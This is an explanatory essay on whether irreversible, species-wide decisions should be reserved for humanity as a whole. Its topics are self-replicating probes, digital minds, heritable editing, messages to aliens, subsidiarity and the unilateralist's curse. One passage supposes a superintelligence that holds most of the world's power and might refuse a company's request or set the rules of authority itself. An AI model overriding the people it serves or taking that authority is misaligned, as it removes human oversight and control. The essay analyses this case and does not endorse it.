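# Irreversible species-wide decisions as matters reserved for humanity as a whole

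## The claim and its background

Some irreversible decisions would change the conditions of human life everywhere. Examples might include sending out machines that spread through the Galaxy and changing human DNA in ways that all later generations inherit. Philosophers and writers on space governance have proposed that only humanity as a whole should have the right to make such decisions, not individuals, companies or single nations. The proposal is modelled on constitutions that reserve certain subjects for the highest level of government. Much of the difficulty with it arises because no constitution has a level of government for the entire species.

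A self-replicating probe is a spacecraft that builds copies of itself from material it finds and sends the copies on. It is also called a von Neumann probe, after the mathematician John von Neumann, who studied machines that reproduce. Cooper (2014), in *The Interstellar Ethics of Self-Replicating Probes*, expects such craft to cross the Galaxy as a colonising wave. *Space governance*, a guide from the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours, compares them to an acorn, which turns earth and sunlight into an oak and so into many more acorns. The guide adds that probes from one short burst of launches might settle most of the places that anyone will ever settle. Whether a probe could copy itself is an open engineering question. Centauri Dreams' *What the Comments Taught Me* (2026) points out that every known way of making metal needs a furnace, and every furnace needs a heat-proof lining that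 the probe would have to make first. If a company solved this problem and wanted to launch a single probe, who would have the right to approve the launch?

Under current law, a single government may authorise a probe to another star. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 calls the exploration and use of space "the province of all mankind", but under Article VI a private company needs authorisation and continuing supervision only from "the appropriate State Party", meaning one country. Other countries have little say. A state must consult before going ahead if it has reason to think that its own project, or its company's, would harmfully interfere with other states' activities in space. A state that fears interference from someone else may also request a consultation, but neither process has to end in agreement. A probe bound for another star might not interfere with anybody's activities for centuries,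 so the duty to consult might never arise.

An American company could get approval quite quickly. Under the Office of Space Commerce's *Space Commerce Certification* (2026), a US government proposal for new kinds of missions, officials would grant a certificate after a set period unless they found significant problems that nobody could resolve. *Department of Commerce Proposes ‘Space Commerce Certification’ Process*, a summary by the law firm Greenberg Traurig, describes the scheme as voluntary, with a presumption of approval and a decision generally within 120 days. Officials would consider national security, foreign policy, international obligations and space safety. A pilot phase opened on 20 August 2026, according to the firm's *Office of Space Commerce Launches Mission Authorization Pilot Program* (2026). Presumably nobody drafted the scheme with replicating probes in mind, and an official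 who understood the application could stop it on foreign-policy grounds. But the US government would still make the decision, and the interests of everyone else on Earth would only be something for it to weigh.

Launching a self-replicating probe is one of three cases that dominate this debate. Once launched, the probe would carry its design, and perhaps its makers' values, to other stars. Its makers probably could not recall it, let alone the copies it made.

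The second case is the creation of far more digital minds than there are humans. Digital minds are minds that run on computers and may have experiences or interests of their own. Deleting them later might amount to killing them, and giving each one a vote would hand political power to whichever minds copied themselves fastest.

The third is altering human nature, either through heritable genome editing (changing the DNA of eggs, sperm or embryos in a way that descendants inherit) or through techniques that might one day let parents permanently set their children's beliefs. Many of the people affected would be born long after others made the choice.

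### Adding a level to the constitution

The standard way for layered governments to settle who decides is subsidiarity, the principle that a decision belongs to the lowest level able to make it well. EUR-Lex's *Principle of subsidiarity*, the European Union's plain-language summary, gives the aim as keeping decisions as close to the citizen as possible. The binding text is Article 5 of the Treaty on European Union, in that treaty's *Title I Common Provisions*. In areas where the Union does not have exclusive power, it may act only if the member states cannot sufficiently achieve the objective themselves and the Union can achieve it better "by reason of the scale or effects of the proposed action".

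The subsidiarity test can justify moving a decision to a higher level, although people usually cite it to keep power local. A town that can run its schools well should run them. But if the effects of a launch reach every country and every later generation, by the same reasoning the decision belongs above the town, the nation and the Union. Anyone who wants to move the decision up must still explain why they think the lower level would decide badly.

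Some constitutions apply the principle case by case, and others list the matters it covers. The *Scotland Act 1998*, which created the modern Scottish Parliament, contains a long schedule of reserved matters. These are decisions that lower levels may not take because they belong to the highest level, which for Scotland is the Parliament of the United Kingdom. The Scottish Parliament's *Devolved and Reserved Powers* describes them as issues with an impact on the whole United Kingdom or abroad. They range from the Crown and the currency to time zones and the date of Easter, and include the control of nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, "human genetics", and the regulation of activities in outer space. British law therefore already keeps two of the three cases above out of a lower parliament's control, on much the same grounds that people now give for keeping them out of any one nation's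 control, but it reserves them to a national parliament rather than to humanity as a whole.

The schedule also illustrates a weakness of lists, since under a scheme of this kind whatever the drafters left out falls to the lower level. Digital minds are not on it, as one would expect of a statute from 1998. A general test of scale and effects would cover an act that nobody had foreseen, but people would have to argue each time about whether the act meets the test. Lists can be amended, and Parliament added Antarctica to this one in 2012 and removed abortion in 2016, but someone has to be in a position to make the change before the unforeseen act takes place.

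Adding humanity as the top level of this structure would require little on paper, only a short list of acts that no nation may perform or license. A sensible list would probably respect what Article 5 calls proportionality, the rule that the higher level does no more than its purpose needs. For example, reserving launches beyond the Solar System does not require reserving every robot on the Moon. The arrangement would differ from Scotland's in two important ways.

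One is where the authority comes from. The Parliament in London kept certain powers when it created the Parliament in Edinburgh, but humanity has no parliament that could do the same. States would have to confer powers on it, as the European Union's members do under Article 5 of the Treaty on European Union, which limits the Union to the competences they have given it. At the world level, states would do this by treaty, which would bind only those that agreed to it. An amendment to the Outer Space Treaty, for example, binds only the states that accept it, and any party may leave at a year's notice, so a country that wanted to license the probe could withdraw first.

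The other difference is that humanity has no body that could exercise the reserved power. The Scottish Parliament may not regulate outer space, but the Parliament in London can and does. If the nations of the world reserved the launch of replicating probes to humanity tomorrow, no body could approve a launch, so the reservation would work as a ban. Some of its supporters would be content with that, but a ban is different from a transfer of authority and requires different arguments.

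### What "humanity should decide" can mean

The phrase covers at least three claims, and writers often move between them without notice.

1. *Nobody may act alone.* A company or country that could launch the probe must hold back unless others agree.
2. *Humanity jointly holds the authority to decide.* The choice belongs to everyone together, and if everyone together says yes, the probe may go.
3. *Nobody should decide yet.* The launch should wait, whoever wants it and however many they are.

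The main argument against acting alone is the unilateralist's curse. When any one of many well-meaning actors can take an action alone, it happens more often than it should, because the most optimistic of them decides. The main argument for joint authority is consent, the idea that people should have a say in changes to the terms of their own lives. The main argument for delay is option value, the extra worth of keeping a choice open while people can still learn more.

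These arguments support different conclusions. Suppose ten companies can build the probe and agree to launch only if most of them think it wise. That would greatly reduce the risk of one overly optimistic company launching on its own, but some eight billion people would still have no say. So the unilateralist's curse, even if the argument is entirely sound, does not show that the decision belongs to humanity. The argument from consent might. But if humanity voted to launch and did so the next day, someone who believes in joint authority would have no objection. Someone who thinks the choice should wait has to say that humanity would be making a mistake even if the vote were unanimous. Their reason for waiting would apply even to the last human alive, if that person had a working probe and could still learn more.

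The claim that authority belongs to everyone jointly implies that no one may act alone. The claim that nobody should launch yet implies the same, but only for now. Because both claims imply it, the bar on acting alone is the easiest of the three to defend, but it implies neither of them and settles the least. The two stronger claims can also conflict. If a large majority of humanity wanted to launch next year, respect for joint authority would favour letting them, while the case for delay would favour stopping them, which raises the question of who would have the right to stop them.

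The literature does not always separate delay from joint authority. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), a paper on the decisions that rapid AI progress might force, suggests an international agreement that nobody should send settling probes out of the Solar System "at least temporarily, or without widespread approval". This wording covers two policies. A temporary ban would stop the probes even if they had widespread approval, while an approval requirement would let them leave as soon as enough people agreed. Later the paper asks only for a high degree of international consensus before such missions, which is closer to joint authority, with states representing people. *How to make the future better* more clearly favors delay, and would postpone widespread space settlement to keep options open.

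The best-known proposal for delay is the long reflection, a period in which humanity, safe from extinction, works out its values before making irreversible choices. In a passage from *The Precipice* quoted in *For A Deep Reflection*, the philosopher Toby Ord imagines people taking their time to decide which future would best realise their potential. Such a period would need protection from any company unwilling to wait. 80,000 Hours argues that if separate groups rush to settle space, agreement among all of humanity becomes much harder to reach, including an agreement to stop and reflect. In practice, people who want delay therefore also need a bar on acting alone, but only as a means of securing that delay.

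### Why the question has become practical

For most of the last century, these questions could be treated as academic. Nobody was close to building a replicating probe or a digital mind, and it seemed likely that only a large state, working in public for decades, would ever get close. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* gives the fullest argument that this has changed. It estimates that, on early 2025 trends, AI systems' research effort was growing at least 25-fold a year, against about 4 per cent for human researchers. To fit a century of technological progress into a decade, total research effort would have to grow roughly 600-fold over that decade, or 10,000-fold with a generous allowance for slow experiments and scarce equipment. In the paper's conservative scenario, AI research effort grows ten million-fold after AI matches human researchers.

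The gap between those numbers is wide enough that the conclusion could survive a good deal of error. The weakest part of the argument is probably the physical one, because a probe is mostly hardware and thinking alone does not manufacture hardware. The paper argues that robots would eventually build factories and more robots without human labour, so industry would grow explosively after research did. That is plausible, but it is a further step, and the probe depends on it more than digital minds do.

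If both steps hold, small groups could do things that once needed a superpower. The paper estimates that sending off ten billion one-kilogram probes at 99 per cent of the speed of light would take a minimum of less than a minute of the Sun's output. By the same physics, one probe would need at least about 5.5 × 10¹⁷ joules, or some eight hours of the world's present energy use. No company could supply that much energy today, but a company that owned a fast-growing industry in space perhaps could. It would also have a motive to hurry if, as the paper tentatively suggests, settled star systems are easier to defend than to attack, because whoever arrived first could then keep them.

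Institutions would meanwhile have less time to respond. In the paper's example, the century from 1925 to 2025 is compressed into a decade, and the Cuban Missile Crisis lasts 31 hours. A treaty conference that still took eight years would span eighty years' worth of events.

AI also raises a stranger case. Suppose people build a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than they are, and it comes to run most of the economy and control most of the force in the world. It is benevolent, and its makers wanted people to go on governing themselves, so it is a deferring superintelligence, one that holds power but leaves certain decisions to humans. The company now asks it to build and launch the probe.

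Telling the system to leave a decision to humans doesn't settle what it should do, because humans disagree. If it does what the company asks, it gives the decision to whoever asked first. If it obeys the company's government, it gives the decision to one nation, much as present space law does. If it refuses, it makes the decision itself. None of these choices is neutral, so to defer to anyone the system needs a rule about which decisions belong to which people. Subsidiarity would supply most of that rule by leaving a person's own life to that person, a town's streets to the town, and perhaps a short list of reserved matters to everyone. If that list is too short, the system will end up doing what the most eager customer wants, and if it is too long, the system will override people in humanity's name on matters that were theirs to decide.

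Small versions of the problem already exist. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* asks what an AI instructed to obey both the United States Constitution and the President should do if the President orders something that may be unconstitutional. That conflict arises within a legal system that has courts, but no such system covers conflicts between a company, a state and humanity as a whole.

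If a superintelligence set the rule for who makes which decisions, it would hold the highest authority there is, and it would no longer be deferring to humanity on the question that settles all the others. It might still give good advice on the rule, since it would be better at political philosophy than anyone now alive. The rule is also easier to agree on before anyone knows who will control the most powerful systems, because every side then has a reason to accept limits. As the paper observes, a guaranteed fifth of the world's power and resources is worth more to a country than a one-in-five chance of all of it. The United States and China could both sign a list of reserved decisions on those terms, but once one of them controlled those systems, it would have little reason to sign.

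## What counts as irreversible and as species-wide

Irreversibility is not a sufficient test for which decisions to reserve for humanity as a whole, because in a trivial sense every act is irreversible. In *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm*, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2008) gives the example of someone who plays tennis instead of working and never gets the afternoon back. He concludes that whether an act is irreversible depends on how people describe it. If they describe it narrowly enough, as this act at this exact moment, nobody can reverse it.

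An irreversible decision is a choice whose main effects nobody can later undo, or can undo only through a sacrifice nobody could bear. An act's main effects are the ones people give as reasons for or against it. The definition is limited to these effects because people with a stake in the matter will otherwise pick the description that suits them. A company might call the launch of its self-replicating probe a short engine test, while an opponent of a new road might call it the permanent loss of one summer's hay. The length of the launch is not a main effect, because nobody objects to the probe on that ground.

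Sunstein thinks people who worry about irreversible harm have two different things in mind, option value and uniqueness. In the uniqueness sense, the loss of a species is different in kind from a loss of money, and no amount of money can make up for it. He finds that option value fits climate change best and uniqueness fits extinction.

Sunstein also points out that permanence alone is no reason for caution, since losing a wisdom tooth is permanent. He argues that a change must also be large and for the worse to justify special precautions. Size matters for reserved decisions too, and "species-wide" is meant to capture it. But "for the worse" cannot be part of the test, because that is usually what people disagree about. Eradicating smallpox would have counted as an irreversible, species-wide decision even though almost everyone is glad of it, because it changed life everywhere and its planners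 meant it to last forever.

### Physical, practical and moral irreversibility

In *The Concept of Irreversibility* (2007), the philosopher Neil Manson distinguishes thermodynamic, medical and economic senses of irreversibility, and asks whether each only describes the world or also evaluates it. The question is also worth asking about decisions, although a different division suits them better.

A decision is physically irreversible if no one could undo it. A radio signal is the clearest example because it travels at the speed of light, so nothing can overtake it. A correction sent a day later will reach every star a day after the original. A probe moves more slowly, so a faster craft could in principle catch it. This sense of irreversibility is purely descriptive, and people can settle disputes about it with physics.

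Practical irreversibility means that reversal is possible but ruinously expensive. Sunstein suspects that most cases lie on a continuum of cost, since people can restore even a lost forest if they spend enough. His later paper, *Irreparability as Irreversibility* (2018), includes losses that people can partly reverse, but not enough. Carbon dioxide already in the air is an example. Machines can remove it, but removing a century's worth would cost far more than governments have shown they are willing to pay. This sense of irreversibility is partly evaluative, because someone has to judge what cost is too high, and a cost that would ruin Bangladesh might not ruin the United States. A loss can also stop being irreversible in this sense if the technology for reversing it becomes cheap.

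A decision can also be morally irreversible, meaning that reversing it would wrong someone who now exists, even if the reversal itself would be easy. Deleting a digital mind might take one keystroke, but if the mind has a claim against deletion, its makers cannot undo its creation without wronging it. Whether a decision is irreversible in this sense depends on contested moral views. Someone who thinks that no computer could have interests would say that creating a billion digital minds is reversible, because deleting them would wrong no one.

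Moral irreversibility also gives people a way to make their choices hard to undo. Governments that want to keep disputed land have often moved settlers onto it, knowing that a later government would be reluctant to evict families from the only home their children have known. The makers of a new kind of mind could do the same much faster. So if moral irreversibility counts at all, the time to decide is before the first such being exists.

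### Three senses of species-wide

A species-wide decision changes the nature of all humans or the conditions they share, whether or not they took part in it. This can mean three things.

In the loosest sense, an act is species-wide if it affects everyone. Taken literally, this covers far too much. When the American central bank raises interest rates, prices move in nearly every country, but nobody proposes that humanity as a whole should decide the rate. This definition is useful only with a threshold for how much each person must be affected, and people will disagree about where to set it.

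In a narrower sense, an act is species-wide if it changes a condition everyone shares, such as the climate or the ozone layer, even if nobody feels a difference yet. The condition has to be one that people rely on, or would rely on if they understood it. Without that requirement, the definition could easily be abused to include any first. The 1969 Moon landing, for example, ended the condition that nobody had walked on the Moon, but nobody's life depended on that condition.

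In the last sense, an act is species-wide if it changes what humans are. Large-scale heritable genome editing would do this without changing anyone now alive, and at first it might not affect them at all. A large asteroid strike would affect everyone but would not be species-wide in this sense, because it would leave human nature unchanged.

### Self-propagation as a marker

Thresholds for cost and effect are hard to apply in advance, so a visible feature that identifies dangerous acts early would help. One candidate is self-propagation, where the thing released makes more of itself without further help from whoever released it. A single replicating probe would become more than a hundred billion after 37 doublings, roughly one for every star in the Galaxy on the lower estimates.

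Self-propagation matters because it lets even a small laboratory affect the whole world, if what it releases spreads by itself. Normally only a large organisation can do that, and large organisations are slow and visible. Self-propagation also tends to make an easily reversed act impossible to reverse, since catching one copy is much easier than catching a million.

As a definition, though, self-copying both includes too much and leaves out too much. Rabbits spread across Australia and jokes spread between people without changing the human condition, while a nuclear war would change it without anything copying itself. A radio signal doesn't count as self-copying, because it weakens as it spreads and makes no new signals. The marker is better used as a reason to look more closely.

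### Hard examples

Suppose doctors make a heritable edit to one of a girl's two copies of a gene. For her the decision is physically irreversible at present. It is also morally irreversible, since nobody could remove the edit from the population without interfering with her freedom to have children. But it is not species-wide. If she has two children, on average one of them inherits the edit, and there is a one in four chance that neither does. An edit that gives no advantage does not tend to spread. So the case for reserving heritable editing to humanity as a whole has to rest on the combined effect of many such choices, or on the first one making the rest more likely.

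A gene drive is a piece of DNA that copies itself onto the partner chromosome, so that nearly all of an animal's offspring inherit it instead of half. While carriers are rare, their number roughly doubles every generation. In theory, a thousand altered mosquitoes would become a billion in twenty generations, though in the wild resistance might stop them much sooner. Releasing a second drive might overwrite the first, but it would leave its own DNA behind, so the decision is at least practically irreversible. It is much less clear whether the decision is species-wide. A drive against malaria mosquitoes would matter enormously in much of Africa and hardly at all in Norway. Under subsidiarity, the decision seems to belong to the countries where the mosquitoes live, a group larger than one nation but smaller than humanity.

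A Mars colony becomes harder to reverse as it grows. Twelve people can come home, but bringing back ten thousand would probably be enormously expensive, and ordering back people who were born there might wrong them. A colony that can feed itself and grow has also begun to propagate. It would be hard to say exactly when any of these changes happened. People on Earth might notice no difference for a century, but their descendants would share the Solar System with a society they had no part in founding. The definitions give no clear answer here. At most, the decision to let a colony become self-sufficient looks more like a reserved matter than the decision to send the first crew.

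Creating a single digital mind is morally irreversible at once if the mind has interests, though its makers could perhaps pause it and keep the file, which may wrong it less than deletion would. Creating one such mind is not species-wide in any useful sense. But copying it takes almost no resources, and if it controls its own copying, the decision to create one may also be the decision to create a billion.

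When a language dies, the loss may be complete and is certainly unique, so it fits Sunstein's idea of a loss that money cannot match. Hebrew returned to daily use because its readers had kept an enormous written record, but a language that nobody wrote down cannot return that way. Yet the loss falls mainly on one people, and typically nobody decides on it. Each family speaks to its children in the language that will get them jobs, and could quickly reverse its own choice.

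The last example shows a gap in this approach. The definitions apply to decisions, but some of the largest changes, such as the buildup of greenhouse gases, don't come from a decision. Sunstein cites the judge Richard Posner's point that these gases accumulate, so their concentration can keep rising even as the rate of emissions falls. Car journeys together have an irreversible, species-wide effect, but no single journey does, so a bar on irreversible species-wide acts would permit every one of them.

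Humanity could reserve a total instead of an act, by setting a ceiling on emissions or on the number of heritable edits of a certain kind and letting nations divide up what the ceiling allows. That would close part of the gap, but it would require much more monitoring. To reserve the launch of replicating probes, an authority needs to watch a few launch sites, whereas to reserve a total it has to count what millions of people do in their own homes. To limit the loss of languages, it would have to tell parents how to speak to their children, which hardly anyone would accept. Some irreversible changes to the species will probably have to stay off any list of reserved matters.

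### Messages to other civilisations

Deliberate radio messages to the stars are a hard case for these definitions, because they can't be taken back and their effects, if any, are unknown. *Speaking Out to Outer Space* counts only 14 between 1962 and 2018, and finds that the senders shifted from political and scientific elites towards companies and individuals.

Cosmic Call shows how few people and how little money it takes to send a message to other stars. According to Centauri Dreams' *Freelancing an Interstellar Message* (2016), two scientists wrote the message, perhaps 20 people helped to send it, and the project cost about $100,000, much of it from small donations. The team used a large dish in Ukraine to target four stars in 1999 and five more in 2003. Ukraine's space agency, alarmed by the press coverage, stopped the transmission after the first star, in effect exercising a veto on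 Earth's behalf. The astronomer in charge went to Kyiv, reassured the officials, and resumed on 30 June 1999.

In February 2015 a group of scientists and others, including the novelist David Brin and Elon Musk, published a statement against sending more messages to possible alien civilisations. According to The Space Review's *Who speaks for Earth, and does it really matter?*, its central demand was that nobody send a message until people around the world had discussed the scientific, political and humanitarian implications. The signatories argued that nobody can know how another civilisation would react. Brin (2015), in *Active SETI*, calls messaging a "brash and irreversible step" that aims to alter one of Earth's fundamental traits. Such a trait is close to the idea of a condition everyone shares.

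Requiring discussion is fairly modest, since the message can still be sent if people disagree. However, according to The Space Review, the statement also required a worldwide consensus. *Costs and Difficulties of Large-Scale 'Messaging'* (Billingham and Benford, 2011) had also called for a moratorium until there was an international consensus. If consensus means that everyone must agree, this amounts to a ban, because somebody will always object.

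The best-known reply comes from Douglas Vakoch, who runs METI International, which promotes messaging. His 2024 conference abstract, *How Stephen Hawking Got It Wrong*, argues that it is too late to hide, because microbes have been altering Earth's atmosphere for two billion years and radio and television have leaked into space for a century. Any civilisation able to travel here, he says, already knows about us. He attributes the remaining fear partly to omission bias, the tendency to assume that doing nothing is safer than doing something.

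Brin disputes the premise because he thinks the leakage is too faint for anyone to detect at such distances. The astronomer Seth Shostak writes in The Space Review that, at 100 light years, equipment like ours would need to be between a hundred and a million times more sensitive to detect it. But our equipment improves about a hundredfold each century, so listeners one to three centuries ahead of us could detect it. If that trend holds, Vakoch is right about old civilisations, which are the only ones that could plausibly harm us.

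His argument is weaker on why anyone should send a message if every civilisation that matters already knows about us. Vakoch answers in Cato Unbound's *The Importance of Active SETI* (2014) that they may be watching in silence, under rules that allow contact only with those who ask for it. That is possible, but a message would then change how they treat us, and he has no way of knowing whether that change, or any reply, would be good for us.

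Sending a message cannot be undone, but a message that nobody ever receives has no effects to reverse. Sending one can therefore count as an irreversible, species-wide decision only if the definition covers what an act puts at risk, judged by what people know beforehand. Almost any new experiment could conceivably affect everyone, so there must also be some reason to think the chance is more than negligible. Whether there is such a reason for messages is disputed.

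Haqq-Misra (2018) argues in *Policy options for the radio detectability of Earth* that more research cannot settle whether messaging extraterrestrials would benefit us. He writes the value of messaging as U = pM − C, where p is the probability that someone detects us, M is the expected value of their response and C is the cost of sending. The decision depends on whether M is positive or negative. He offers a proof that no procedure can determine this before we detect extraterrestrial intelligence. The proof turns the question into the halting problem, which is to determine whether a given computer program will ever stop. Alan Turing showed that no general method can solve that problem. If Haqq-Misra is right, a moratorium on messaging until we know more would in practice last until we detect extraterrestrial intelligence.

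Haqq-Misra's proof does not work. To show that his question is unsolvable, he would have to show that solving it would also solve the halting problem. He shows the converse, that solving the halting problem would settle his question, which is also true of many easy problems. His conclusion may still be roughly right, because it is difficult to learn the intentions of beings nobody has met. But evidence can shift the odds without settling the matter. In the same Cato Unbound exchange, the economist Robin Hanson expects astronomy to reveal much more about how common alien life is, and he would keep quiet in the meantime.

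Staying silent also causes a permanent loss. Vakoch points out that each year of delay in sending a message delays any answer by a year. This is a case of what Sunstein calls irreversibilities on all sides. Sending is still less reversible than waiting, because a civilisation that stays silent this year can send a message next year but cannot return to silence once it has sent one.

### The rule on replies

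Scientists who search for extraterrestrial intelligence (SETI) have had a rule about replying to signals since 1989. The current version is Principle 7 of the International Academy of Astronautics' *Declaration of Principles Concerning the Conduct of the Search for Extraterrestrial Intelligence* (2026). Under it, researchers should respond to a confirmed detection by cooperating with international consultations, held through the United Nations and other broadly representative bodies, on whether to reply and what to say. "Pending the outcome of such consultations, no reply should be sent." In its press release, the Academy (2026) calls replying a decision that "belongs to all of humanity", which is about as plainly as any professional body has claimed that a matter is reserved for humanity as a whole.

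Only a small group of people shaped the text. Garrett, Denning and colleagues (2025) report in *SETI Post-Detection Protocols* that the drafters invited more than 350 people to comment on the August 2025 draft and received 30 responses on its content. The wording on replying to extraterrestrial signals was the most contested part. An October 2024 draft was stricter than the 2010 rule, the August 2025 draft was softer, and in September the drafters restored the flat instruction not to reply. They left how the consultations would work to a separate agreement, which nobody has written yet.

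Nobody can enforce the rule either. In *Some Thoughts on the Future of Technosignature Searches*, Crawford (2026) agrees that such decisions cannot be left to individuals or even single states, but he describes the existing principles as entirely voluntary and has little confidence in the United Nations as it stands. Cowing (2017) reports in *SETI vs METI Dispute* that Vakoch thinks a duty to consult before replying is unenforceable. Once astronomers publish the position of a source, anyone with a big enough transmitter can answer it.

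A footnote to Principle 7 deliberately excludes messages sent before any detection, and the history of that exclusion is bitterly disputed. Brin, who helped draft a second protocol on sending messages, writes in Cato Unbound's *Trust Me, I Know Exactly What’s Out There!* (2014) that the protocol called for prior discussion for more than ten years, until supporters of messaging packed the meetings and removed the clause. Vakoch, however, writes in Cato Unbound that the academy's SETI committee voted on such a clause three times and it never won a majority. He suspects that some of the 45 members were unsure what would count as consultation and doubted that the United Nations would debate undetected aliens. He still thinks anyone planning to transmit has a duty to foster international discussion.

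There is a case for treating replies differently from first messages. A reply has a known recipient, so its effects are no longer speculative, whereas a message sent blindly to a nearby star will most likely reach nobody. But the distinction makes less sense if the worry is about revealing ourselves, since someone who has aimed a signal at Earth presumably knows we are here, while a blind message might inform someone who didn't. *Reworking the SETI Paradox* (2020), which favours messaging, says that preventing unauthorised transmissions is impossible and recommends guidelines lenient enough that senders will choose to follow them. According to *The Search for Technosignatures* (2026), no policy currently guides or limits first messages, and a group with access to a large dish can send one without asking anyone.

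## The unilateralist's curse

Groups that can each send messages to other stars without asking anyone are exposed to the unilateralist's curse, which Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) described in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*. In one of their examples, twenty countries could each cool the Earth by releasing sulphate particles into the atmosphere. Nineteen decide against it, but the twentieth estimates that the benefits outweigh the harms and goes ahead, and the temperature falls for everybody.

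When twenty countries honestly assess an act and nineteen conclude against it, the one in favor can still decide the outcome by acting alone. The nineteen are usually a better guide, although the twentieth could be right.

### How the model works

Suppose N actors are each considering the same act, such as launching a self-replicating probe. The act has a true value V for the common good, which is negative if the act would be a mistake. Each actor estimates V with a random error, independent of the others' errors, and acts if the estimate is above zero. Let F(x) be the probability that an error is smaller than x. An actor refrains from a bad act with probability F(−V), all N refrain with probability F(−V)^N, and at least one goes ahead with probability 1 − F(−V)^N.

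If V = −1 and the errors are normally distributed with mean zero and standard deviation one, a single actor wrongly goes ahead 16 per cent of the time. At least one of five actors goes ahead 58 per cent of the time, and at least one of twenty does so 97 per cent of the time. If the five actors instead vote and abide by the result, they wrongly go ahead only 3 per cent of the time.

Each actor is still right 84 per cent of the time in the larger group, but the decision now follows the highest estimate, and the highest of twenty estimates is usually far too high. Auctions have the same problem, known as the winner's curse, because the bidder who most overestimates an item's value tends to win. Bostrom and colleagues also compare their result with the Marquis de Condorcet's jury theorem. In that theorem, a majority becomes more reliable as more people vote, provided each is more likely to be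 right than wrong and their errors are unrelated. Adding competent people to a group therefore makes it safer when they decide by vote, but more dangerous when any of them can act alone.

V in this example is measured in multiples of the typical error, so V = −1 could be a catastrophe if people's estimates of what a probe would do for humanity differ enormously, as they probably do. If the harm were three times the typical error, at least one of five actors would go ahead less than 1 per cent of the time. The curse is therefore a problem mainly for acts that people understand poorly, which would include most acts on any list of reserved matters.

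The best-known historical example is the introduction of wild rabbits to Australia. In 1859 Thomas Austin, a wealthy landowner, had rabbits sent from England so that he could hunt them. According to *A single introduction of wild rabbits triggered the biological invasion of Australia* (Alves, Carneiro and colleagues, 2022), 24 animals landed at Melbourne on Christmas Day. Their descendants spread at about 100 kilometres a year, and within 50 years they occupied an area thirteen times the size of their native range. Rabbits now cost Australian farming about A$200 million a year, and *The impact of integrating rabbit haemorrhagic disease virus (K5) release with pindone baiting*, a study of rabbit control, reports that they affect 322 threatened species.

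Bostrom and colleagues point out that many people could have introduced wild rabbits and only Austin did. But the case fits their model less well than they suggest. The Texas television station KVIA reports that settlers had imported rabbits at least 90 other times over the previous 70 years. Those rabbits were mostly tame, as Alves and colleagues explain, and their populations died out or did not spread. So everyone in 1859 had the same misleading evidence that rabbits were harmless, and Austin's neighbours might well have voted to let him release his. Austin also wanted rabbits to shoot, whereas the model assumes that people act for the common good. The case better supports a simpler point, that when many people are free to try something that can spread by itself, one unlucky attempt is enough to cause harm.

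### Three ways to lift the curse

Bostrom and colleagues propose a principle of conformity, under which someone who could act alone for the common good should become less likely to do so, by enough to cancel the curse if everyone in the same position did the same. They suggest that people can comply by sharing information, discounting their own estimates, or deferring to the group when deciding whether to act.

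Sharing information works if the actors disagree because they know different things. Something like this seems to have happened with mirror bacteria. Immune systems might fail to recognise these hypothetical microbes, which would be built from mirror images of the molecules in ordinary life. In *A Policymaker's Guide to Mirror Life*, Glickstein (2026) thinks scientists might be able to make mirror life in ten to thirty years. In December 2024, 38 scientists published a warning. Leading researchers in China, the United States and Europe now agree that nobody should create such bacteria, including several who had previously been trying to (Carnegie Endowment, 2025). This is encouraging because, under the curse, the optimists' opinions matter most. But a single optimist who has not heard the argument, or who disagrees with it, could still go ahead. Some of the campaigners write in Think Global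 Health that self-restraint among scientists is not enough and has to become policy. In The Biologist's *Danger in the mirror*, one biosecurity expert is disappointed that no moratorium exists yet.

Information itself can also be dangerous. Scientists who know how to make a virus spread through the air cannot consult widely about whether to publish the method without revealing it.

Actors can discount their own estimates without communicating with each other. An actor's choice makes a difference only if nobody else goes ahead. So before launching a probe, a company should assume that everyone else who could launch one has considered it and declined, and ask whether launching still seems wise. Sensible bidders at auctions do the same by offering less than they think the item is worth.

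Bostrom and colleagues work out how large the discount should be in a simple case. They assume that the act's true value and each actor's error are drawn from standard normal distributions, and that all the actors use the same threshold. A lone actor should act on any estimate above zero. With two actors, each should act only on an estimate above 0.54, and with four, only above 1. A lone actor who gets an estimate of exactly 1 should expect a true value of about one half, because high estimates are partly luck. If three other actors have also made estimates and all are below 1, the expected value falls to zero.

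The discount prevents most harmful launches and few good ones. Without it, four actors launch a probe worth −1 about half the time; with a threshold of 1, they do so 9 per cent of the time. They still launch a good probe, worth +1, 94 per cent of the time, down from almost always. But the actors have to know roughly how many of them there are and how large their errors tend to be, and Bostrom and colleagues doubt that real people can do the calculation.

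Deferring in action requires less of people's reasoning. The actors can keep their own opinions as long as they do not act on them alone, which Bostrom and colleagues summarise as "comply in action, defy in thought". Almost any rule works if it picks a decider without regard to that person's optimism. Their example is letting the tallest person decide, which in the case above would cut the chance of a mistake among five actors from 58 to 16 per cent. A majority vote does better because it uses everyone's judgement. Where a vote is impossible, each actor can try to imagine how one would go.

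They also suggest deferring to existing laws and customs, provided that these would lift the curse. National law lifts it only within a country. If twenty governments can each license a probe, a company can apply to all of them, and the most optimistic government decides. The curse then operates between governments. The principle of subsidiarity requires an explanation of why the lower level would decide badly, and this one doesn't assume that any government is corrupt or careless.

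### The recombinant DNA moratorium

Bostrom and colleagues' main example of deference comes from genetics. In the early 1970s biologists learned to make recombinant DNA, which joins DNA from different organisms, and some worried that an altered microbe might escape and cause disease. In 1974 Berg, Baltimore and nine colleagues called for a pause in a letter to *Science*, *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*. According to the history *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate*, the pause covered two kinds of experiment: giving bacteria resistance genes that their species lacked, and joining genes from animal viruses to plasmids, the small loops of DNA that bacteria copy and pass on. Many scientists protested, but the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980* reports that everyone observed the moratorium,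 which it calls the first voluntary one in the history of science.

The pause lasted about seven months. In February 1975 about 150 scientists, along with lawyers, officials and reporters, met at Asilomar in California and agreed, over loud objections, that the work should resume under strict guidelines. *The Curious Incident of Crick in the Night-Time and Other Asilomar Enigmas* names James Watson among those who opposed the pause at the meeting, although he had signed the letter calling for it.

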